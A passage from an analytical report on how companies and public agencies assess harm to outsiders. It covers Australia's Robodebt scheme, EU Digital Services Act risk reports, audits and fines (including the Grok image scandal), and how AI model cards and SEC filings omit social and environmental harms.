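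Selbst expects firms to use that discretion as they do elsewhere, with lawyers wanting to avoid creating evidence for lawsuits and product teams wanting to launch on time. Drawing on research into how companies absorb other laws, he argues that firms will reshape a duty to consider harm to society to fit these routines. A firm might appoint a responsible officer, adopt a template and train its staff without changing any product. This can happen without bad faith, because each department is doing its normal job.

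He still supports the idea, because he thinks assessments have two purposes and that one can be achieved even if firms comply half-heartedly. The first is to make firms notice and reduce harm early, though he expects slow progress there. The other is to leave a record from which regulators and researchers can learn what firms are building and which problems they run into, and even a patchy record is better than none for this. He also hopes assessments will help change the industry's culture over time, so that engineers come to treat them as part of the work.

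There is some anecdotal support for the hope that assessments will change organisations' culture. A participant in the Dutch pilots recalled that "no one was thinking about privacy before" the GDPR, and expected fundamental rights assessments to change organisations as the GDPR had. The case for learning from past assessments is weaker in Europe than in Canada. Researchers can't learn from a data protection assessment that stays in a company's files, and a summary of a public body's fundamental rights assessment may leave out the details they need. Publication can also make assessments less candid, because a firm that expects hostile readers will write more cautiously. A regulator could avoid this by demanding the full document in confidence and publishing findings across many firms.

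Making the assessment a condition of getting something the firm wants can also reduce the dependence on goodwill. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* defends impact assessments as useful for accountability, based on work with England's National Health Service. Under the institute's design for a national collection of medical images, a developer that wanted access would first have to assess its project and discuss it with patients. A committee that controlled the data would then decide whether to grant access. The developer would still supply most of the knowledge, but it would no longer make the final decision on whether its assessment was good enough.

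### Robodebt

Public agencies, like companies, can fail to count harm to the people they serve, even though they have no shareholders. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a severe example, which a Royal Commission has documented in unusual detail. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme in 2014 and 2015 to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits.

The system divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, by 26 and compared this average with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone on benefits truthfully reported no income for the first 13 fortnights of a year, then found a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight. Their annual income is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate that they had failed to report A$1,000 in each of those first 13 fortnights. Recipients who couldn't prove otherwise,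 sometimes years later, received a demand for repayment.

Officials saw the problem months before the scheme began. In January 2015, a manager at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, told Human Services that his department did not support the proposal, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. He wrote that it was probably unlawful and inaccurate, and that it went against the reason for assessing income every fortnight, which was to provide payments "when income support recipients are most in need". His objection considered recipients' interests, but it described the harm in policy terms and did not estimate how many people would receive a false debt.

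The objection did not reach the ministers who made the decision. The Royal Commission found, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts, that the proposal sent to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacles to it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of the other department while they prepared the proposal. It cleared four of the six people it investigated, and did not refer the other two for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence of a crime.

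Outside scrutiny did not correct this either. After heavy public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated on his own initiative and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. Wilson had emailed colleagues in early 2015 with concerns about the "smoothing process". The scheme continued until November 2019, shortly after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

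The Royal Commission's preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), remarks on "how little thought was given" to the Robodebt scheme's effect on recipients. Some of them killed themselves. The Royal Commission found that the departments may have reviewed individual deaths, but that the deaths did not lead either department to substantively review how it was raising debts, as the National Indigenous Times' *Morrison government was warned "robodebt" would cause harm, especially in Indigenous communities* reports. Internal auditors might have examined the whole system, but *Robodebt's Real Lesson* (2026), from the auditors' professional body, IIA-Australia, relays one expert's view that they were "never in the loop".

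Most of the financial loss eventually came back to the government, so the returning share in the externality model was high. Alleged debts came to about A$1.76 billion, and IIA-Australia puts the total financial impact on the government at well over A$2 billion, including later settlements. But the loss came back years later and fell on taxpayers, while the officials who designed the scheme had been under pressure to find savings in the 2015 budget.

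The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it requires a change in the law, and that officials consider the vulnerabilities of the people each compliance programme will affect. Canada's directive covers simple rule-based systems, so it would have gone further by requiring the department to publish its assessment before launch. Article 27 of the AI Act would probably not have applied, because it covers public benefits only where the agency uses AI, and the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people, such as dividing a year's income by 26.

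## What happens when platforms must assess risks to society?

The AI Act's rights assessments won't start until December 2027, but another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the risks they pose to society. Companies have been publishing the results since late 2024.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the law selects companies by their reach. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, which brought the number of companies to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

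Article 34 requires each company to examine four areas of risk at least once a year: illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and a broad fourth group that includes gender-based violence, public health, children, and physical and mental well-being. The company's own legal bills and reputation aren't on the list. The company has to consider how its own choices contribute to each risk, and *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) lists the relevant choices as recommendation algorithms, content moderation, terms of use, advertising and data handling. The company must also assess these risks before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them.

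Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards, so a company can't legally record a serious harm and do nothing. Every year the company must hire and pay an independent auditor. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the company must follow the recommendations or justify its refusal. The European Ombudsman notes that the company must publish the risk assessment and the audit. The Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In principle, these rules fix several weaknesses of Europe's data protection assessments, which companies can usually keep private.

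### What the reports contain

X, Elon Musk's social network, split the four areas into 13 assessments in its report on the year to June 2025. X (2025) rated the residual risk in most of them as low or medium. When choosing further safeguards, X considered the remaining risk, the effect on rights such as free expression, and its own "economic capacity". Considering economic capacity brings the company's costs back into an assessment that is supposed to be about everybody else, though the law requires only proportionate measures and no company can spend without limit.

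*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined the risk assessment reports of eight social media platforms and found that each used its own method, except that Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, shared one. A "low" risk rating from X therefore doesn't mean the same as a "low" rating from TikTok. Regulators had not told the platforms which method to use.

The numbers in the reports can be hard to interpret too. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) note that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the synthetic content on the platform. TikTok would have labelled nearly all such videos if users posted 80 million, but only about a tenth if they posted 800 million.

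The law's categories cover people who don't use a platform, since an election or a wave of gender-based violence affects them too. But they benefit less from the safeguards, because many of those X describes are controls for account holders, such as blocking, muting, hiding and unfollowing. A woman with no account can't mute a fake picture of herself, and she may not know it exists. X's moderators might remove it, but only after somebody finds it.

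How a company explains a risk also affects which safeguards it considers. Liberties and EPD, two European organisations working on civil liberties and democracy, reviewed the second round of reports. They checked, among other things, whether each platform attributes risks to its own structure or to misuse by others. X acknowledges that its recommendations can amplify harmful posts, but it also writes at length about "bad actors" and offline problems that spread to the platform.

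X's report has a section on consulting stakeholders, and X says it worked with civil society organisations around elections. But the assessors it lists are its own managers, engineers, lawyers and board, plus unnamed "external resources". As in most of the 68 environmental statements, the organisation that asks for outside views also sets the final rating.

### When the auditor disagrees

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews the first-round audits of all 19 services that had one. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them. The auditors mostly checked procedure, such as whether the platform had documented a process and linked each risk to a safeguard, and most of their opinions were positive. At least three auditors recommended clearer rules on when a new feature needs its own assessment, but they did not tell a client that a particular feature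 should have had one.

Only X received negative opinions on its risk duties. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found basic gaps in how X had assessed its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it. FTI also objected that X had counted its policy of leaving more borderline posts up, while showing them to fewer people, purely as a safeguard. FTI thought the policy might also create risk, because the posts stay up, and expected X to assess both effects.

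X declined to follow the recommendations. It argued that the Commission was still investigating the same duties, that their scope was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the next round it hired a different firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. BDO was following guidance from an industry group of audit firms, whose stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

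Changing auditors is legitimate, and other EU rules on auditing sometimes require it. But the guidance means that auditors scrutinise a platform least where regulators are most worried. In the first round, auditors withheld opinions on the risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission has since fined AliExpress over those duties and issued preliminary findings against the other three.

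Pornhub refuses to verify the age of everyone who visits its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected this argument too and rated the company as non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, Scott and Jahangir report. Pornhub may be right about where its visitors would go, but it is counting harm on other companies' sites as a reason against a safeguard that would reduce its own traffic.

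### What the Commission found when it checked

In 2026 the European Commission issued its first fine for a bad risk assessment, charging the online marketplace Temu €200 million. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping rather than evidence about its own site. The Commission had an independent organisation buy products from Temu as an ordinary customer. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of some chemical or had small parts that could come off and choke a child.

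AliExpress, another marketplace, was fined next, for €550 million. It had relied on a single measure that captured only part of its moderation (Ernicke, *Digital Services Act*) and had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products (Cyprus Mail, *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches*, 2026). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it didn't reflect the improvements the company had made (Corder, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, 2026).

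The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) sets out a case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission thinks that Meta misjudged both the probability and the severity of the risk and paid too little attention to known tricks, such as AI-made videos of public figures seeming to recommend investments. Meta had identified the risk of scams, and the risk stayed largely unchanged through its first four annual reports. If the Commission is right, Meta partly underrated this harm and partly disregarded it. Meta can still reply before any final decision.

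| Company | Users or customers exposed | Outsiders exposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temu | Shoppers | Children given unsafe toys | €200 million fine, May 2026 |
| AliExpress | Shoppers | Owners of counterfeited brands | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
| Meta | People who see scam advertisements | Public figures whose faces scammers use | Preliminary finding, December 2026 |

These are the best-documented examples of self-assessments that were too favourable, because a regulator with access to internal evidence checked them. But most of the harm fell on the platforms' own users and customers. Temu underestimated the danger of products such as chargers that catch fire, even though shoppers who are harmed can buy elsewhere next time. The cases suggest that companies undercount harm whenever it has little effect on them, whoever the victim is, but they can't show that outsiders fare worse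 than customers.

### Meta's automated reviews

Before a risk can appear in an annual report, someone inside the company has to notice it. In May 2025 NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews in which staff checked new features for risks to privacy and society. In most cases a product team would fill in a questionnaire and get an instant decision, a list of risks identified by an AI system, and conditions to meet before launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human experts for new and complex issues. An internal announcement said that decisions about products and data in the EU would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

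Automation could help outsiders in some respects, because software can put questions about non-users in every review and has no personal ties to the product manager. But the answers come from a team that wants to launch, and a reviewer who has only the questionnaire can't easily tell what the team left out. Meta's assurance also depends on people or software correctly identifying low-risk features before anyone has examined them closely. Comparing features cleared by people with features cleared by software would help settle the matter, but Meta doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

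### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, many people on X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress real people in photographs. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, they used ordinary photos posted online, and the victims included women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The people in the pictures were outsiders, whether or not they had accounts on X.

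In its August 2025 report, X claimed that all its products go through safety checks before release, and that it identifies features likely to have a critical impact on the risks in Article 34. But Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found no mention of Grok as a potential risk in any of X's first three annual reports. Grok had been on the platform since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

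The third report covers a period that ended in June 2025, so it could hardly have described a wave of images that came months later. The duty to carry out an extra assessment before launch is more relevant. X doesn't seem to have published one for Grok's image tools, though it may have written one.

The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026. In the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it said that the risks "seem to have materialised" and had exposed people in the EU to serious harm. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced those risks, and whether X sent it the required assessment before deploying Grok's functions. These are still questions. The Commission has not found that X broke the law here, and by early December 2026 it appeared not to have issued even preliminary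 findings. Ten months is not unusual, since the Temu case took 19 months from opening to fine and the scam case against Meta took well over two years to reach a preliminary finding. (X's €120 million fine from December 2025 was for separate breaches of transparency rules.)

Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a "related system", which Article 34 also covers. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, reads the law similarly, because the law mentions "algorithmic systems" and a generative chatbot is one. X might argue that Grok lies outside an assessment of the social network because it is a different product from a different company, but Vergnolle and CREATe's reading seems right for a chatbot that people can summon in a reply to someone's photo. If the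 Commission agrees, X should have included Grok when it set the scope of its assessment.

X may also have scored its risks incorrectly. Vergnolle quotes one of X's reports as calling the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" because X judged its controls to be working. X's assessment of the protection of minors focused on checking ages and on what children could see on the platform, so it missed children who have never used X but whose photos a stranger gives to Grok. Ordinary detection tools may also miss the resulting images, because many of them match uploads against known abuse images, and a newly generated image is not yet among them.

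X's 2026 report, which followed the scandal, acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But Scott and Jahangir found that X mostly treated the risk as coming from images made elsewhere.

X announced restrictions on Grok in January 2026, and the Commission promised to assess them carefully, according to Reuters' *EU will carefully assess X's promised changes to Grok, spokesperson says* (2026). In June, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and some of an American politician, on Grok's own website, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports. Clubic adds that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, put the Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million in its filing for a stock market listing. Investors therefore had an estimate of what the episode might cost the company,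 but X's public risk reports had by then not assessed what Grok might do to the people in the pictures.

Even a perfect report from X would cover only part of this harm. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that 46 of the women members, about one in six, were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, though they found live manipulated images of only eight. Most such material is on sites too small for the risk duties to apply, often outside the EU. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which doesn't depend on self-assessment, took effect on 2 December 2026. Vergnolle wonders whether enforcing the existing rules would have been better than adding a new one.

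### Have the duties made companies more honest?

The best argument for the DSA's reports is that they make technology companies discuss publicly the risks they may pose to society. Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, says such documents are rare. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies described AI as an emerging threat in 2025 but considered it across all kinds of harm in 2026. Google added the risks of people turning to AI when thinking about suicide and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots, and Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime, none of which an enterprise risk assessment would have made public.

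This is good evidence that the law has made companies publish more, but weaker evidence that it has made them notice more risks. Lawsuits and news stories about chatbots and suicide came before Google's new entry, so Google's staff presumably already knew about the risk. Nobody can compare the published reports with what the same companies would have written privately without the DSA. Scott and Jahangir also point out that the reports don't establish that anyone is safer.

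Publication does give other people something to check. Temu's own reports were part of the evidence against it, and Vergnolle could look for Grok in X's reports only because X had to publish them. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, describes how national regulators and the Commission searched the first round of reports for the most common risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the board of national regulators responsible for that search needs to examine the companies' assessments more critically and draw on work by academics and civil society.

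How well this works depends on how easily someone other than the platform can measure the harm. A regulator can estimate how many of Temu's chargers are dangerous by buying some. It can also test whether Grok will undress a volunteer in a photo, but that doesn't show how many people Grok has undressed without their consent. Researchers can count the images that users posted publicly, but the regulator needs X's records to count the ones that users kept or shared privately. Most of the people in those private images don't know the images exist, so they don't know to complain.

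## Which harms do AI companies' published documents leave out?

The Digital Services Act specifies which kinds of harm platforms must assess. AI companies have more choice about which harms to cover in most of the other documents they publish about risk. They write technical reports mainly for potential users of a model and annual filings for potential shareholders, and neither group has much need to know about harm to outsiders. Researchers have compared thousands of these documents with one another and with records of real incidents, so we can see which harms they tend to leave out.

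### Technical reports

Developers usually release a model with a technical report, which many call a model card or system card, that describes the model and gives test results. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) checked how such reports cover seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. They scored 186 reports released with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. A source got 0 for a subject it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test.

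Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues collected the sources. They searched for independent work one subject at a time, so the papers they found had almost always tested that subject. The higher average shows that independent researchers explain their tests well, but it doesn't show that every model has been tested on every subject.

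The differences between subjects within developers' own reports are more revealing. Weighting Reuel and colleagues' quarterly averages by the number of models gives these yearly scores:

| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | January to September 2025 (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Bias | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
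| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In 2022, developers gave more detail about environmental impact than about sensitive content, but by 2025 they had almost stopped reporting environmental impact. A changing mix of developers may account for some of the fall, though Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting had declined across successive models from the same companies. Meta, for instance, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release.

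Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8%) mentioned the people who label data and moderate content. Some of these workers spend their days looking at material that the model must learn to refuse. Only the developer knows how many people it hired, in which countries and on what terms, and how much computing power went into training, so nobody else can reliably report its labour practices or electricity use. A developer that leaves out bias hides little, because anyone with access to the model can test for it.

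Profit can't be the whole explanation, because non-profit developers' reports were no more detailed on average than companies', and governments' were less so. Universities and non-profits did report better on environmental impacts, though.

### Why toxic output gets tested

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. Several said that sensitive content gets attention because it affects reputation. One said that businesses focus on toxicity because it is "in the corporate risk management model", whereas bias and unequal performance have less to do with reputation. Another said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

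A company that tests for hate speech to protect its brand also protects the people the hate speech would target. But the same motive works against outsiders when publishing information about a harm would embarrass the company. One interviewee said companies say nothing about the environment because it has become a touchy subject and they don't want to look bad. Another said their company plays down bias because of the political climate.

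Some interviewees gave a more innocent reason, that sensitive content is easier to measure. Researchers have worked on it for longer, while several of the other subjects remain vague, and small organisations lack the staff to invent new tests. Even energy use can be hard to measure, because some firms that rent out computing power won't tell a developer where their data centres are.

Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain the fall in environmental reporting well, since developers had reported this information three years earlier. It is a better explanation for privacy. Reuel and colleagues also apply it to moderation labour, but less convincingly, because a company doesn't need a new scientific method to state what it paid its moderators. Ten interviews are too few to show how common any of these motives is, and people outside Europe and North America were much less likely to respond to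 the invitation. Still, the interviewees had little reason to invent unflattering motives for their own industry.

### What developers warn about

Well-known models account for only a small part of the documentation. On Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share models, developers had posted about 461,000 model cards by July 2024. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues searched these cards for sections about risk. Only 14% of the cards had one, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information. In nearly 53,000 cases, the developer had left the website's template text unchanged.

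Rao and colleagues extracted 37,401 mentions of risk from the other cards, many of them copied from card to card. They compared these with 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks that researchers described in earlier studies, and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database. A language model did most of the sorting, and its results matched a human's on 84% of a sample of 50 risks.

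Developers wrote mainly about discrimination and toxic output, which made up 44% of their mentions and 27% of incidents, and about the model's own failures and limits (37% and 24%). They don't ignore outsiders altogether, because the victims of a biased system have often had no say in its use. But they seldom wrote about other people using the model to do harm. Malicious use made up 4% of their mentions, compared with 17% of the researchers' risks and 22% of incidents. One card for a video-generating model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", which could help fraudsters, but didn't say whom this might hurt.

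Developers also said little about socioeconomic and environmental harm, which made up under 2% of their mentions, compared with 18% of the researchers' risks. Only 4% of incidents were of this kind, but that doesn't justify the developers saying so little about it, because slow harms seldom become incidents.

This is weak evidence about large companies. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models on Hugging Face are adaptations of someone else's, and a hobbyist who copies a risk section may be short of time. The evidence does suggest that people who build models tend to think first about a model's errors, although in the recorded incidents outsiders were often harmed when a model did exactly what its user wanted.

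### What companies tell investors

A company can publish a model card with little detail without breaking any law, but it has less freedom in its securities filings. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks every year, and investors can sue over misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares.

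Accountants call this test financial materiality. Under impact materiality, a company must report its serious effects on people and the environment even if they will never cost it anything. Under double materiality, it must report whatever passes either test.

Under financial materiality, an outsider's loss matters only to the extent that the company ends up bearing it, and only if that amount is large for a company of that size. A serious fault in the invented tenant-screening software would cost tenants $45 million, of which the company would end up bearing $4.5 million. That is nearly a quarter of its $20 million in assets, so its investors would want to know. If a company with annual revenue of $400 billion sold the same software with the same fault, tenants would lose just as much, but the company could honestly tell investors nothing about it, because it takes in $4.5 million every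 six minutes.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, examined more than 30,000 annual filings for 2020 to 2024 and found that the share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% to 43%. More than a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, so many of these companies were concerned about AI they did not sell.

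The researchers then read the latest filings of 50 companies sentence by sentence. The average filing had 11 sentences about legal risks from AI, such as new regulation and copyright claims, eight about competition, and only five about risks to society, a category that includes cyberattacks and fraud. Even those five may be mostly about risks to the company. For example, when Baker Hughes, which sells energy technology, warned that attackers were using AI, it was telling shareholders about a danger to their investment.

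None of the 50 companies, which included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, mentioned environmental harm from AI, job losses caused by it, or the pollution of public information with AI-generated content. The large technology companies often blamed risks to society on others, such as customers who misuse a model or suppliers of faulty data, and rarely on their own design decisions. X's risk reports for European regulators similarly focused on "bad actors".

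### Incidents against filings

These omissions matter more if the missing harms happen, so Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents with what the companies involved had told investors. They collected 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies. Of their 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved at least one company with a filing in force before the incident and another afterwards.

They sorted both the incidents and the risks in the filings into the 24 types of the MIT repository. If a company had disclosed the relevant type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing, they counted the incident as disclosed. Otherwise they counted it as missed. (Seven incidents, whose risk type companies had disclosed and then dropped, belong to neither group.)

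In November 2024, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet's filings had warned about that type of harm. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithm cut visits to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, threatening their income and the freedom of the press. No Alphabet filing mentioned a risk of this kind, before or after the changes.

Companies had not disclosed the risk type for half of the 1,901 incidents, and the proportion varied with the kind of harm. They had disclosed it for 67% of system failures (errors, breakdowns and successful attacks on a system) but only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms (damage to public information, disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power). The third group, representational harms, consists of discrimination and toxic content that affect groups of people or society.

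| Kind of harm | Incidents | Missed overall | Missed in earlier years | Missed recently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 796 | 33% | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Representational harms | 203 | 60% | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 169 | 98% | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |
| All incidents | 1,901 | 50% | 68% (2022) | 26% (first half of 2026) |

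The gap between system failures and social system harms could in principle come from differences in how much companies disclose overall. Some companies disclose many more types of risk than others, and all of them disclose more than they used to. If social harms happened to be concentrated in early years or at companies that disclose little, they would look neglected even if companies treated them no differently from system failures.

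To check this, Allmendinger and colleagues left the filings unchanged and randomly reassigned the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, repeating this 1,000 times. In the shuffled records, companies had disclosed the risk in advance for 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms, compared with 62% and 1% in the real record. The timing and length of companies' lists therefore explain some of the gap, but not why companies disclosed almost none of the social system harms in advance.

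The gap also appears within individual companies. Thirteen companies had both kinds of incident, and their advance disclosure rate was 52 percentage points higher for system failures than for social system harms, compared with 61 points across all the incidents. Alphabet had disclosed the risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. The figures were 61% and 4% for Meta, and 60% and 0% for Microsoft. Within each company, the same legal department wrote the warnings about both, so differences in general openness between companies can't explain the gap.

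The results depend partly on how the researchers drew the categories. They did not count a warning about chatbots giving wrong answers as a warning about damage to public information, although the two are related. When they used seven broad domains instead of 24 types, the share of all incidents missed fell from 50% to 42%. A looser match would probably narrow the gap for social harms too, but it seems unlikely to close a gap this large.

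### Outsiders who can sue

Companies missed 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society. These categories don't separate insiders from outsiders, since a man whom the police arrest because of a faulty face match is both an individual and an outsider. He can hire a lawyer, whereas people can't easily sue when public debate becomes a little less trustworthy.

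On this reading, the filings fit the externality model quite well. Companies are more likely to disclose a harm when someone is likely to make them pay for it, whether or not that person was a customer. Discrimination and privacy violations can lead to complaints and compensation, and companies disclosed a fair number of them. In most fraud incidents, a third party or a user had misused the system, for example to run scam advertisements with deepfakes on Facebook. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post, and companies missed 42% of fraud incidents. When they had not warned of fraud in advance, they added it to the next filing 25% of the time, compared with 9% for incidents in general. Allmendinger and colleagues interpret this as a sign that disclosure catches up once companies come under pressure.

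The harms that companies leave out don't always fall on outsiders. Amazon had disclosed the risk type in advance for only eight of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of its 72, even though many of these incidents were failures that harmed the companies' own workers, users and business. Such incidents may have been too small to matter to investors in companies that large.

Even when a company discloses a risk, it may not mention the people who would be harmed. Among incidents involving AI failures and limitations, which include crashes of cars with driver-assistance software, 383 had a matching disclosure. In 245 of these, the relevant passages mentioned only harm to the company, such as liability or lost revenue. A carmaker can therefore describe a fatal crash as a legal and reputational risk without mentioning the pedestrian who was killed, and the researchers will rightly count the risk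 as disclosed.

### The improvement since 2022

The share of incidents that the filings missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Representational harms, most of whose victims have little power over the company, went from being almost always missed to almost never missed. These declines are the best evidence that companies are not determined to keep harms to outsiders out of their filings.

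How much the increase means depends on why companies added the warnings. It began after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and overlapped with new rules in Europe and the United States. Companies began to disclose many types of risk at about the same time, which suggests a common cause, but Allmendinger and colleagues can't tell what it was. Lawyers may also have noticed that a warning takes almost no effort to add and helps if investors sue later.

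Many of the new warnings are vague. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. When a risk that a company had already disclosed led to an incident, the company left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases, and in another 44% it reworded the passage without adding anything about that type of risk. Companies reported fewer than 2% of all the incidents. Cybersecurity provides a precedent. SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to warn about attacks whether or not they were particularly exposed, which weakened the link between a company's warnings and its later breaches.

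Social system harms have hardly shared in the improvement. Companies missed 98 of 99 such incidents before 2024 and 67 of 70 since.

### Documents for other readers

Under SEC rules, companies write their filings for investors, so it would be unfair to judge them on filings alone. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected 539 documents, including annual reports, sustainability reports and statements of AI principles, from the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They checked whether each company acknowledged any of the same 24 risks anywhere in these documents, and a plain statement that the risk exists was enough to count.

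Saeri and colleagues found that 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk, and they estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. Of the top 100, 71 reported some action to reduce AI risks but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported action without acknowledging any risk.

A wider range of documents does reveal more acknowledged harms to outsiders. Of the top 100, 41% acknowledged discrimination, the most common risk, 16% acknowledged environmental harm, and 12% acknowledged disinformation and similar attempts at influence. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues had found no mention of environmental harm in their 50 filings. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that companies know about some harms that they don't mention to investors.

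Only 3% acknowledged rising inequality or unemployment. None acknowledged the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, or people losing a shared sense of reality because of personalised misinformation.

Saeri and colleagues then compared these figures with 272 AI risk experts' ratings of how severe the harm from each risk was likely to be between 2025 and 2030. The two were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.16 across the 24 risks (confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). Three of the five risks that experts rated most severe were among those that companies acknowledged least: concentration of power, competition between developers at the expense of safety, and AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

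Companies in sectors that experts considered more vulnerable to a risk acknowledged it more often. This partly supports the objection that a food manufacturer, for example, need not warn shareholders about an AI race, which has little to do with its business. A company could also reasonably object that experts' forecasts are not facts. But the companies that experts considered most responsible for a risk, because of their role in the industry, were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged that an AI system might act against its designers' or users' goals.

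This evidence covers only what companies publish. As Saeri and colleagues point out, a company may manage a risk without saying so, or mention it in public and do nothing. Microsoft's public template would require a team to write about people a housing product might harm, but the completed assessment would normally stay inside Microsoft. Allmendinger and colleagues stress that an incident missing from a company's disclosures doesn't show that the company broke securities law. They observed disclosures, not costs, so they can't say whether the harm to the Turkish news sites cost Alphabet nothing or whether Alphabet failed to report the cost.

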